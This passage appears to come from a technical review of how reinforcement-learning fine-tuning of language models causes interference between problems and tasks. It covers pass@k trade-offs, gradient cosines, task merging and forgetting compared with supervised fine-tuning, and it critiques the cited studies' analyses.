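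More parameters generally gave a better trade-off. When Tcheng and Zhu scaled each update so that success on the other tasks was 90 percent, the 8-parameter update raised the bowls by about 3 millimetres and the 256-parameter update by about 36. They trained each version only once, and the reward was for how the robot moved, so the results may not apply to mathematics. TinyLoRA also confines changes to each matrix's strongest directions, which ordinary RL seems to avoid, and changing those directions may cause some of the harm. Even so, training very few parameters doesn't guarantee little interference, and training more can make it easier to find an update that doesn't disrupt other tasks.

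## Experiments that measure interference between individual problems

Average scores can hide losses on individual problems, so researchers measuring interference have to follow each problem while the model trains on others. They have tracked success rates, the probabilities of particular answers and the directions of gradients, mostly for mathematics problems.

### How training on some problems changes the answers to others

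Suppose that an update trains a model on answer y to problem A, and that y′ is an answer to a different problem B. For a plain gradient step, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derive the effect on y′:

change in log π(y′|B) ≈ η × s × h(A, y)·h(B, y′)

Here η is the learning rate, s is the score that GRPO gives to y, and h is the gradient of an answer's log probability. If the inner product is positive, raising the probability of a right answer to A also raises that of y′, and lowering the probability of a wrong answer, which has a negative score, also lowers that of y′.

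Computing these inner products over billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the change directly. They sampled four answers to each training problem from the base model, then recorded how much each update during GRPO training changed the log probability of the correct ones. They count a negative average change as negative interference. This measurement includes any effects of curvature and the optimizer, which the formula leaves out.

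These experiments used three models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the 1.5-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Math, trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Each run took 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight answers per problem. A run therefore covered at most 32,000 problems, less than one pass through the data, so nearly all the change measured on any one problem came from updates for other problems.

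As training went on, each update changed the probabilities of the base model's answers more, and the correct answers became less likely on average. Clipping did not prevent this. The share of probability changes that exceeded the clipping limit stayed steady for problems in the training batch but grew for the base model's sampled answers.

Over the same period, the 1.5-billion-weight model's average pass@1 on four benchmarks rose, but its pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, pass@1 rose from 16.8 to 24.0 percent and pass@256 fell from 70.7 to 65.1 percent. Across the three models and four benchmarks, the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts fell in ten of the twelve cases.

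A lower probability for the base model's right answers doesn't always mean that the model has become worse at a problem. Suppose the base model gives each of two right answers a probability of 0.2, and training changes these to 0.50 and 0.02. The chance of solving the problem rises from 40 to 52 percent, but the average log probability of the two answers falls by 0.69. In general, if the success chance moves from p₀ to p, the average change is

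log(p/p₀) − KL(q₀‖q)

where q₀ and q describe how the probability is divided among the right answers before and after training. The KL term is never negative, so a shift from one right answer to another looks like harm. Pass@k avoids this problem because it depends only on p.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore checked the two measures against each other. For pairs of checkpoints from the same run, they compared the change in the log probability of correct answers to benchmark problems with the change in pass@128. They plotted the correlation and called it strong, but gave no coefficient in the text. Both measures fall when p falls, so some correlation is inevitable, and finding one doesn't establish what caused the decline.

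Their most concrete example of interference is a change in how the Qwen2.5-Math models solve problems. The models solve some problems by writing Python code and others by reasoning in prose. Prose was initially more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva. By the end of training, the problems that favoured prose had led the model to almost stop writing code on all problems, including those in Minerva.

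### Which updates lower pass@k

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall in pass@k to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If a model gets one of eight answers to a problem right, its estimated chance of success is 1/8, and its pass@256 is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. The true chance may be lower, but even at 2 percent, pass@256 is 0.994. More training on such a problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it still changes the model.

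Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, on about 7,500 problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

This account, like that of Nguyen and colleagues, involves interference between problems. The benchmark problems were not in the training data, so any drop in the success rate on one of them must come from updates for other problems. The two accounts disagree about which updates cause the drop.

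Repeated training on the same problems can't be the whole explanation. In the 1.5-billion-weight model that Nguyen and colleagues trained, pass@256 fell below the base model's less than halfway through the first pass over the problems. But many of those problems were probably solvable from the start, so the claim that training on solvable problems causes the harm could still be right.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested that claim by restricting updates to problems that the model answered correctly a particular number of times out of eight. Training only on problems it got right zero times raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, while training only on those it got right one, four or eight times tended to lower pass@256, more so as the number rose.

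This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but the comparison changes both the difficulty of the problems and the direction of the update. Training can only make the sampled answers less likely when all eight are wrong, and more likely when all eight are right. (Ordinary GRPO would skip both kinds of problem, but this experiment used fixed rewards of +1 and −1.) The harm might therefore come from reinforcing right answers rather than from training on easy problems.

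The scores on OlympiadBench suggest that both the weight on right answers and the choice of problems matter. Ordinary training with the fixed rewards lowered pass@256 from the base model's 78.5 percent to 68.7. A method that keeps all the problems but gives right answers less weight lowered it only to 74.6. Chen, Zheng and colleagues combined that weighting with their own method, which mostly skips problems the model already solves, and pass@256 stayed at 78.5. In this comparison, reducing the weight on right answers prevented more of the loss than skipping solved problems did.

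They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model becomes able to solve some new problems.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar remedy that trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong and penalizes the model for losing the base model's answers. For the 7-billion-weight model on Minerva, it gave a pass@256 of 71.7 percent, compared with 60.7 for GRPO and 66.9 for the base model. Pass@1 was about the same as with GRPO. Since the method combines problem selection with a penalty, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

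### Why training for pass@k can lower pass@1

Both remedies shift training towards hard problems. Barakat and colleagues examine a possible cost of doing so. Their test for negative interference, as before, is whether the inner product of the gradients of two prompts' success chances is below zero. They treat this product as a kernel, a function that gives a similarity for every pair of inputs:

κ(A, B) = g(A)·g(B)

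If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, κ is the average of h(A, y)·h(B, y′) over pairs of sampled answers, where any pair that includes a wrong answer counts as zero.

The derivative of a prompt's pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, with respect to its success chance p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, so by the chain rule

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × g(A)

Each prompt's gradient therefore has the same direction under pass@k training as under pass@1 training, but is scaled by a weight that depends on the prompt's difficulty. For k = 8, the weight is about 3.8 at p = 0.1 and 0.0000008 at p = 0.9, so a hard prompt can have millions of times the weight of an easy one.

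The two objectives can conflict only when training averages over multiple prompts. Suppose a model solves each of nine easy problems 90 percent of the time and one hard problem 10 percent of the time. Raising a certain weight by δ raises the chance of success on each easy problem by δ and lowers it on the hard one by 2δ.

The average slope for pass@1 is (9 × 1 − 2)/10 = 0.7, so training for pass@1 raises the weight. For pass@8, the easy problems contribute almost nothing to the average slope, which is about −0.77, so training lowers the weight. Lowering it by 0.01 reduces the success rate on the easy problems from 90 to 89 percent and raises it on the hard one from 10 to 12 percent. Average pass@1 falls from 82.0 to 81.3 percent, while average pass@8 rises from 95.7 to 96.4 percent.

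To state the general condition, Barakat and colleagues give each prompt an agreement score, a(A), which is the inner product of g(A) and the average gradient over all prompts, ḡ. If w is the pass@k weight, then

(pass@k gradient)·(pass@1 gradient) = mean of w × a = mean(w) × ‖ḡ‖² + cov(w, a)

The first term can't be negative, so the objectives conflict only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it. This requires the heavily weighted prompts, which are the hard ones, to point against the average. Barakat and colleagues prove that if the prompts that disagree are all harder than the others by a clear margin, the conflict appears once k is large enough.

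They looked for this pattern in two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using MATH problems that each model solved either very often or very rarely. Hard problems mostly had negative agreement scores and easy problems had positive ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, with 86 hard and 464 easy problems, the average score was 0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@k weights. For the 7-billion-parameter model, only 29 of the 656 problems were hard, but the average still changed sign, from 0.030 with equal weights to −0.274 with pass@k weights. The gradients covered only the final hidden layer, about 4,000 dimensions, so these scores may not represent the whole model.

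Barakat and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for pass@8 with LoRA, five times, each time on 2,000 problems. On 500 held-out problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8 to 85.5 percent and pass@1 fell from 70.1 to 67.7 percent. The cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients fell from 0.03 at the start to −0.07 by step 125 and −0.25 by step 500.

The cosine turned negative early and pass@1 kept falling, as the theory predicts. A matching run trained for pass@1 would help separate the weighting's contribution to the fall from other effects of the training. The result also concerns averages over problems, so it doesn't show which problems got worse.

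### Training on one problem at a time

If a model trains on a single problem, any change in its performance on another problem must come from updates on the first. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images and text, on one problem at a time, using GRPO with a small LoRA adapter and 16 answers per step. After each stage, they picked a new problem that the model solved some of the time.

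| Stage | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6/16 | 5/16 | 4/16 |
| After 500 steps on problem 1 | 16/16 | 5/16 | 2/16 |
| After 500 steps on problem 2 | 8/16 | 16/16 | 7/16 |
| After 650 steps on problem 3 | 11/16 | 16/16 | 16/16 |
| After 200 more steps on problem 1 | 16/16 | 5/16 | 9/16 |

Problems 2 and 3 belong to a family of four variants of one question. Before the last stage, the model answered the four variants correctly in all 64 attempts. Retraining on problem 1 raised its score from 11/16 to 16/16 but lowered the family's score to 23/64. Accuracy on MATH500 also fell, from 86.8 to 84.8 percent. With only 16 attempts per problem, chance could explain a change of two or three correct answers, but not the family's fall from 64 to 23.

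Training on problem 2 halved success on problem 1, and retraining on problem 1 then undid most of the success on problem 2. Training on problem 3, which is closely related to problem 2, left success on problem 2 at 16/16. This is roughly what one would expect if the gradients of problems 1 and 2 conflict and those of problems 2 and 3 agree.

The timing doesn't fit such a simple explanation, because the loss came well before the gain. After 25 steps, the family had already fallen to 22/64, while problem 1 was still at 10/16. Similarly, in the first 50 steps of training on problem 2, problem 1 fell from 16/16 to 10/16 while problem 2 rose only from 5/16 to 6/16.

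Restarting training may have contributed, for example if it reset Adam's running averages. But starting training on problem 3 did no such damage to problem 2, so restarting is unlikely to be the whole cause. A control run that restarted training on one of the family's own variants would help settle this.

Comparing gradients just before the retraining would probably not have revealed the coming damage, because the gradient is almost zero when the chance of success is close to 100 percent. Much of the damage must have come from curvature, or from gradients that appeared only after the weights had begun to change.

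Two smaller models behaved differently, although Cui and colleagues chose different problems for each. In the 2-billion-weight model, the score on the first problem reached 16/16 and stayed there through both later stages. In the 4-billion-weight model, 700 training steps on one problem lowered its score from 5/16 to 0/16. The same steps lowered the score on a second problem from 11/16 to 0/16 and raised the score on a third from 3/16 to 16/16.

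The model's gain on the third problem can't be a by-product of learning the first, because the model had become worse at the first. The update probably changed something more general in how the model answers. Each of these sequences was run only once, so it is unknown how often such large effects occur.

### When gradients don't seem to conflict

Interference may also explain why a model never learns some problems. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied hard problems, which a model initially solved less than 10 percent of the time. Some stayed below 10 percent throughout training, even though the model had found correct answers to them. These "unlearnable" problems made up 17 to 30 percent of the hard problems for three models.

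One hypothesis was that the gradients of wrong answers cancel those of right ones. Chen, He and Zhao measured the cosine between these gradients, both within each problem and across the training data, and treated a negative cosine as a sign of interference. Within each hard problem, the gradients were very similar at first. During training, they began to oppose each other for the problems the model learned but stayed aligned for the unlearnable ones. Across the training data, the results were similar for the learned and unlearnable problems. The researchers concluded that there was little interference.

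That conclusion holds only if each gradient already includes the sign of its answer's GRPO score. For plain gradients of log probability, the formula from Nguyen and colleagues implies the opposite. A wrong answer has a negative score, so if its gradient is aligned with a right answer's, making the wrong answer less likely also makes the right one less likely. We would expect plain gradients to have high initial similarity, because right and wrong answers to the same problem often share much of their wording. These cosines are therefore weak evidence against interference within a problem.

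Another of their experiments is stronger evidence against interference between problems. They trained a model on only the unlearnable problems, with 64 answers per problem instead of eight, and success still hardly improved. The easier problems were no longer in the training data, so they can't have been interfering with the unlearnable ones. Even SFT on correct answers from a larger model didn't help.

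Chen, He and Zhao also compared the gradients of correct answers to different problems. In a Qwen model with half a billion weights, the gradients of easy problems had cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another. The gradients of unlearnable problems had low similarity to those of every group, including other unlearnable problems. By the first-order rule, training on other problems should have little effect on the unlearnable ones. This resembles the separation view, but here separation is a disadvantage, because what the model learns from other problems should do little to help it solve these.

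Unlike Chen, He and Zhao, Barakat and colleagues found that the gradients of many hard problems pointed against the average gradient. Both groups computed each problem's gradient from correct answers only, so that choice doesn't explain the disagreement. But Chen, He and Zhao used a much smaller model and computed gradients for a randomly initialized LoRA adapter, while Barakat and colleagues used the final hidden layer of larger models. Hard problems may conflict with the rest only in some models or some parts of a model.

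Results on the unlearnable problems also hint at interference. When training continued for much longer, success on some of them rose sharply, while performance on the validation problems dropped.

### Opposite signs behind a positive cosine

Two gradients with a positive cosine can have opposite signs on individual weights, as the orthogonal gradients in the five-weight example do. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 but opposite signs on the second weight.

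*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared the gradients from several paraphrases of the same instruction during supervised fine-tuning. The cosines between these gradients were consistently positive, but for 57 percent of the weights, at least two paraphrases' gradients had opposite signs. Averaging the gradients discarded about a fifth of their magnitude.

Despite these figures, the paraphrases' gradients mostly agreed, as one would expect of instructions that mean the same thing. If the signs were random, half the weights would show a conflict with two paraphrases, and 94 percent would with five. Averaging also reduces magnitude even when gradients don't oppose each other. Five orthogonal gradients of equal length lose 55 percent of their magnitude when averaged, while a loss of a fifth corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.55.

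Even so, the sign conflicts seem to affect what the model learns. Sadrieh developed two training methods that choose the sign with the greater total gradient for each weight, then average only the gradients from paraphrases that agree with it. In fully fine-tuned models, these methods nearly halved the variation in performance between paraphrases of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. One method first removes small gradient entries and the other removes entries at random. Both worked, so the benefit probably comes from the choice of sign.

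Sadrieh also found that the conflicts were concentrated in the early layers. Of the experiments on individual prompts, this one comes closest to locating the conflict within a model. The finding loosely fits the concentration view, but a layer contains millions of weights, and 57 percent of all weights is far more than a few. The training was supervised, so the finding also doesn't show where conflicts occur in the sparse updates of RL.

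None of these studies compared interference on the weights that training changed with interference on those it left unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues measured answer probabilities, and Cui and colleagues counted correct answers. Barakat and colleagues compared gradients, as did Chen, He and Zhao, but only on a single layer or an adapter. Together, the studies show that training on some problems can make a model worse at others, but they don't show whether the separation view or the concentration view is correct.

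The retraining experiment in *ReSI-Math* would be a good starting point for testing whether changes to a few weights cause the loss. One could repeat it with all weights trainable and save the model before and after performance on the family of problems collapses. One could then restore the most sensitive changed weights to their values before the collapse and, separately, do the same for an equally large random set of changed weights. If restoring the sensitive weights recovered performance on the family much better than restoring the random ones, that would favour the concentration view. Problem 1 would also need testing after each restoration, because undoing the whole update would recover performance on the family too.

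## Four reasoning tasks trained in sequence or in parallel

The strongest case for the separation view concerns whole tasks rather than individual prompts. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, code and logic. Learning the four tasks one after another with RL improved the model at all of them, whereas SFT left it worse at all of them than before training. The researchers attribute the difference to RL's sparse and nearly orthogonal updates.

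### Training in sequence

The base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by training on a larger model's answers. RL used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt, no KL penalty and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. SFT used solutions written by stronger models and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The sequential experiments and the measurements of weight changes used LoRA adapters, while the main merging experiments trained all the weights.

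The tests were MATH500, six science and medical subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, logic puzzles about knights and knaves, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The table gives percent accuracy with LoRA. The sequential runs trained on mathematics first, then science, code and logic, while the mixed runs trained on all four together.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
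|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| SFT, in sequence | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| SFT, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| RL, in sequence | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |
| RL, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |

Zhu and colleagues summarize this as an average gain of 24.9 percent for sequential RL and an average loss of 23.1 percent for sequential SFT. These are averages of relative changes, and the gain and the loss are each about 8 percentage points.

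Logic accounts for 70 percent of the points that sequential SFT with LoRA lost, while the other three tasks lost about 3 points each on average. This is odd because logic was trained last, so no later task could have overwritten it, and SFT on logic alone raised accuracy from 31 to 35 percent. The earlier stages must have either stopped logic training from working or changed something like the length or format of the model's answers. Logic accuracy also fell with full training, ending at 11 percent.

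Training on one task at a time gives a cleaner measure of interference between tasks. SFT on one task lowered accuracy on the others by 5.1 points on average, while RL raised it by 2.3 points. RL lowered accuracy on an untrained task in only one of twelve cases, when training on code reduced mathematics accuracy by 0.4 points.

RL on mathematics alone raised science accuracy by 7.6 points, more than half of the 13.6-point gain from RL on science. Training on one of these tasks mostly helps the others, perhaps because they all reward some general habit, such as finishing an answer properly.

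The mixed runs are closer to ordinary training, where different prompts contribute to the same updates. With LoRA, mixed RL did worse on every task than RL on that task alone, by 5.3 points in science and by 0.4 to 2.1 points in the others. With full training, the average shortfall was 0.4 points for the 1.5-billion-weight model and 0.9 for a 7-billion-weight one. The shortfall could come from interference or from less training on each task.

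### Small updates at right angles

About 20 percent of the weights moved by more than 10⁻⁵ under RL, compared with 93 percent under SFT. The average length of the update was about 0.03 for RL and 7.4 for SFT. The cosine similarity between updates for different tasks was around 10⁻⁵ for RL. For SFT, its absolute value ranged from 0.1 to nearly 1, and some pairs of updates pointed in opposite directions.

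In these LoRA runs, "sparse" mostly means that most of the weight changes are small. A LoRA update is the product of two matrices, so almost none of its entries are exactly zero before it is added to the stored weights. The 80 percent of weights whose changes fell below the threshold still moved slightly.

The length of 0.03 can't be that of the whole model's update. If a fifth of 1.5 billion weights moved by at least 10⁻⁵, the total length is at least √(3 × 10⁸ × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.17. The figure is probably an average over parts of the model, such as its weight matrices. If the cosines are averages too, positive and negative values may have cancelled.

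#### What chance predicts

Two random vectors with n entries typically have a cosine of about 1/√n. For 1.5 billion weights, that is

1/√(1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

The measured cosine of about 10⁻⁵ is therefore what one would expect from two updates that have nothing to do with each other.

The number of dimensions alone explains this near-orthogonality, although Zhu and colleagues attribute it partly to sparsity. Suppose each update changes a random fraction p of the n weights, by equal amounts with random signs. The two updates then share p²n weights, so their inner product is typically p√n times the squared size of a change. The product of their lengths is pn times that squared size. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore typically 1/√n whatever the value of p, so two dense random updates are as close to orthogonal as two sparse ones.

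A cosine this low is also hard to reconcile with how much training on one task improved performance on others. If the updates for mathematics and science shared a component with 1 percent of each update's length, their cosine would be about 10⁻⁴, several times the chance level. Either the shared component was smaller than that, or the improvement came through directions that the two updates did not share, as in the five-weight example.

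Noise may explain both the low cosines and the short updates. As described earlier, successive SFT gradients point almost the same way, while successive RL gradients have almost no common direction. After 1,000 steps, a weight pushed steadily one way ends up 1,000 step lengths from where it started, while one pushed at random typically ends up about 32 away. The SFT learning rate was also 3.3 times as high. Together these differences would make the SFT update about 100 times as long as the RL update, which is within a factor of three of the measured ratio of about 250. An update made mostly of accumulated noise would be nearly orthogonal to any other run's update, even if the small useful part of it interfered with what the other run learned.

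LoRA could lower the cosines further. One of its two matrices usually starts random, which confines early weight changes to a random subspace. In a layer with 1,536 inputs and an adapter of rank 64, as here, the updates from two runs with identical gradients but different random starts would have a cosine of about 64/1,536 ≈ 0.04. If the SFT runs shared a random start and the RL runs did not, part of the gap between the SFT and RL cosines would come from the adapters.

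The cosines between the tasks' SFT updates don't straightforwardly explain the conflicts either. When two tasks' updates point in similar directions, a small step for one would ordinarily help the other. Only the pairs with opposed updates fit a directional explanation, and a large update in any direction can harm another task through the curvature of the loss.

### Why RL gradients might interfere less

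Zhu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on the fact that GRPO's scores for a prompt sum to zero. Let hₖ be the gradient of the log probability of the k-th of G answers, and sₖ the score that GRPO gives it. The prompt's gradient is

g = (1/G) Σ sₖhₖ

Now split each hₖ into the group's mean, h̄, and a deviation dₖ from that mean:

g = (1/G) (h̄ Σ sₖ + Σ sₖdₖ) = (1/G) Σ sₖdₖ

The mean drops out because Σ sₖ = 0, so only differences between the answers' gradients matter. If all the answers had the same gradient, their contributions would cancel and the prompt would have no effect.

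The squared scores average 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the length of g is at most the root-mean-square length of the deviations. Averaging over prompts gives a limit on the expected inner product between tasks A and B:

|E[g(A)·g(B)]| ≤ V(A) V(B)

Here V is the root-mean-square length of a task's deviations. Nothing cancels in SFT, so its limit is M(A) M(B), where M is the root-mean-square length of the full gradients. In a sample of 200 prompts per task, the deviations in RL had a length of about 0.01 and the gradients in SFT had a length of about 7.1, so the limits are roughly 0.0001 for RL and 50 for SFT.

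The derivation is correct, but it limits the size of the gradients' inner product, not their cosine, so the RL gradients could point in exactly opposite directions and still satisfy the limit. Making both gradients a thousand times smaller makes their inner product a million times smaller but leaves the angle between them unchanged. This rescaling also makes little difference to training with Adam, which divides out the overall scale of the gradients.

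To explain the angle, the paper argues that the deviations for different tasks are independent vectors with a mean of zero, which are almost always nearly orthogonal in many dimensions. But the gradient weights each deviation by its score, and the weighted average isn't zero. If it were, the model would learn nothing. Since training samples the two tasks independently,

E[g(A)·g(B)] = E[g(A)]·E[g(B)]

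The noise averages out, leaving the inner product of the two tasks' true gradients. Sampling the tasks independently does not affect whether those gradients agree or conflict. For example, if raising some weight makes the model more likely to finish its answers, the mathematics and science rewards will both increase it, even when the samples are independent.

An appendix derives an upper limit on the cosine, under the extra assumption that every answer's gradient is a large component common to both tasks plus a small remainder. RL cancels the common component, so the limit depends on how closely the remainders align, which still needs to be explained. Even if no two remainders had a cosine above 0.01, the limit for groups of 16 answers would be 0.19, far above the measured value.

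A large common component would also be surprising in on-policy training, because the gradients of log probability for one prompt average to zero over the model's own answers (see the section on the diagonal Fisher). The mean h̄ of 16 independent answers should then be mostly sampling error, and the deviations should be about 97 percent as long as the full gradients. Zhu and colleagues found that they were only about a tenth as long. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely answers and might create a common component.

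#### RL without zero-sum scores

If zero-sum scores prevent interference, RL without them should cause more forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Retaining by Doing* with the REINFORCE algorithm, scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each of three tasks and measured the average change in performance on the others.

| Training task | SFT: gain / change elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain / change elsewhere | GRPO: gain / change elsewhere |
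|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

REINFORCE did more damage than GRPO after training on instruction following, but none after training on the other two tasks. It also learned less, which makes it easier to avoid forgetting. Still, it gained 8.6 points on general knowledge without losing any elsewhere, while SFT gained 11.1 and lost 38.5 elsewhere. The method described earlier, in which Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, amounts to the same scoring rule and also caused little forgetting. Zero-sum scores may help, but they can't be the main reason that RL causes so little forgetting.

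### Adding up separately trained updates

If the updates don't interact, one could train a model on each task separately and add all the weight changes to the base model. Zhu and colleagues call this Parallel-RL. They tried it with full training on the 1.5-billion-weight model and its 7-billion-weight counterpart.

By their measure, the summed RL updates retained 94 percent of single-task performance in the smaller model and 95 percent in the larger one. The summed SFT updates retained about 66 percent. This measure divides the merged model's total score by the total for the single-task models, so it also counts what the base model could already do. Without any fine-tuning, the base models would score 80 and 90 percent.

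It is more informative to ask how much of the gain from training survived.

| Test | Base, 1.5B | Single-task RL, 1.5B | Summed RL, 1.5B | Gain kept, 1.5B | Gain kept, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.0 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 81% | 64% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 26.9 | 32.7 | 32.3 | 93% | 49% |
| MMLU (science) | 34.9 | 51.8 | 48.0 | 78% | 67% |
| GPQA (science) | 32.3 | 39.9 | 37.4 | 67% | 89% |
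| Logic puzzles | 31.0 | 44.0 | 39.0 | 62% | 17% |
| LiveCodeBench | 15.0 | 21.6 | 18.4 | 52% | 26% |

Averaged over the six tests, the merged models kept about 71 percent of the gain at 1.5 billion weights and 52 percent at 7 billion. The tasks interfered substantially, though far less than with SFT, where the merged models fell below the base model on every test. Some of the shares for individual tests are rough. RL improved the larger model's logic score by only 6 points, and the merged model kept 1 of them. A separate table gives that merged model a logic score of 68 instead of 63, which would mean it kept the whole gain.

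The best evidence for separation comes from leaving out one task's update at a time. In the smaller model, this lowered accuracy on the omitted task by 7.1 points on average and raised accuracy on the other tasks by 0.6. Each update was needed for its own task and had little effect on the others. One exception was that leaving out the logic update raised the code score from 18.4 to 20.3 percent, recovering more than half of what code had lost when the updates were merged.

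Merging updates from different tasks can produce less than the sum of their separate gains. With LoRA, RL on mathematics, logic and code separately raised science accuracy by 7.6, 6.1 and 3.8 points. If these effects were independent, adding all three updates should have raised it by about 17.5 points, but the merged model without the science update gained only 3.8. Science accuracy wasn't near a ceiling, since training on science alone raised it by 13.6 points. The three updates may have produced the same improvement in different ways, or they may have interfered with each other.

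The size of the updates also had little effect on performance. Averaging the four updates instead of summing them makes each a quarter as large, but the smaller model still gained an average of 6.1 points with averaging, compared with 6.6 with summing. If performance responded linearly to update size, averaging would have kept only a quarter of the gain. Each update was apparently much larger than its task needed, so the merging test doesn't measure first-order interference.

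A merging method called TIES discards the smallest changes, keeps only the stronger side where updates push a weight in opposite directions, and averages what remains. It raised the average gain from 6.6 to 8.0 points in the smaller model and from 3.3 to 5.1 in the larger one. This is some evidence for the concentration view, because resolving disagreements on shared weights seems to have repaired part of the damage. But the improvement may instead come from discarding small changes or from averaging.

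Sequential RL did better than merging, with an average gain of 10.2 points in the smaller model, compared with 9.3 points from training on each task separately. Sequential training computes each gradient at the current weights, so it can adjust to changes made for earlier tasks, while merging adds updates that were computed independently. The success of sequential RL is therefore weaker evidence of separation than it seems. A short further round of RL on 5 percent of the data likewise raised the merged model's average gain to 10.7 points.

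RL tasks can also interfere with each other. Zhu and colleagues trained another model on logic games such as sudoku and mazes. Merging it with the mathematics model lowered performance by 4.0 percent on mathematics and 6.0 percent on the games, and merging it with the code model lowered performance by 3.3 and 4.9 percent. Merges of some public RL models have failed outright. Near-orthogonality from high dimensions alone should protect any pair of tasks, so interference must also depend on the particular tasks.

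### Change in the model's answers

Sparsity is one of the differences between RL and SFT that could explain why RL forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues compared several of these differences in the image-classification experiment mentioned earlier, training a small network hundreds of times with different methods and settings. The network first learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones and, at the same time, to recognize items of clothing. The researchers then trained it further on the digit task alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot.

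The network could solve the digit task in many ways, since any even label counted as correct for an even digit. SFT trained it on one arbitrary choice of labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. RL rewarded any label with the same parity as the digit, so the network could stay close to what it already did.

The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained, using a quadratic fit.

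| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from original to trained outputs, on the digit task | 96% |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 93% |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 80% |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Weight change, largest stretching effect | 58% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 34% |

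This comparison includes no score for sparsity, which Shenfeld and colleagues ruled out with the 32-bit run described earlier. The Fisher-weighted measure is relevant to the concentration view because it gives most weight to changes in the parameters that the old task is sensitive to. It predicted forgetting better than the unweighted sum did, but much worse than the change in outputs did.

They also manipulated KL divergence directly. For each image, they calculated the correct labelling closest to the network's original outputs, then used those labels for SFT. This caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT can therefore preserve old abilities if its training answers are close enough to what the model would already have given. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL.

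Their explanation for RL is that it reweights answers the model already gives. Discarding the wrong answers and keeping the proportions among the right ones is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes every answer correct. Each RL step moves the model towards that nearby target. They prove that, under idealized conditions, RL ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model.

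KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably in larger language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on general knowledge, SFT on a larger model's answers led to a higher KL divergence than SFT on the model's own initial answers (48 versus 39) but less forgetting (28.9 points versus 34.6). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that RL preserved performance on earlier tasks better than SFT despite a larger KL divergence. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two runs whose outputs had drifted equally far, by a measure other than KL divergence, retained 83 and 95 percent of earlier performance.

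### On-policy data

Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data itself. They illustrate this with a model whose output distribution has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training on samples from the target, as in SFT, stretched the new peak and drew probability away from the old one, while training on the model's own samples, as in RL, moved the new peak into place and left the old one largely intact.

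The result depends on having two humps. With only one, the RL-like objective forgot slightly more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge compared with 0.64. RL also began to forget when the new target was far from where the model started. The separation here is between kinds of answers rather than between weights. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar contrast mathematically, in which SFT on new data alone eventually gives the old hump no probability, while RL with a suitable KL penalty keeps it. The RL runs on the four reasoning tasks had no such penalty, though.

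In language models, SFT on correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch mostly prevented this and gave accuracy similar to or higher than SFT on a larger model's answers. So the answers apparently need to come from a fairly recent version of the model being trained.

### The learning rate

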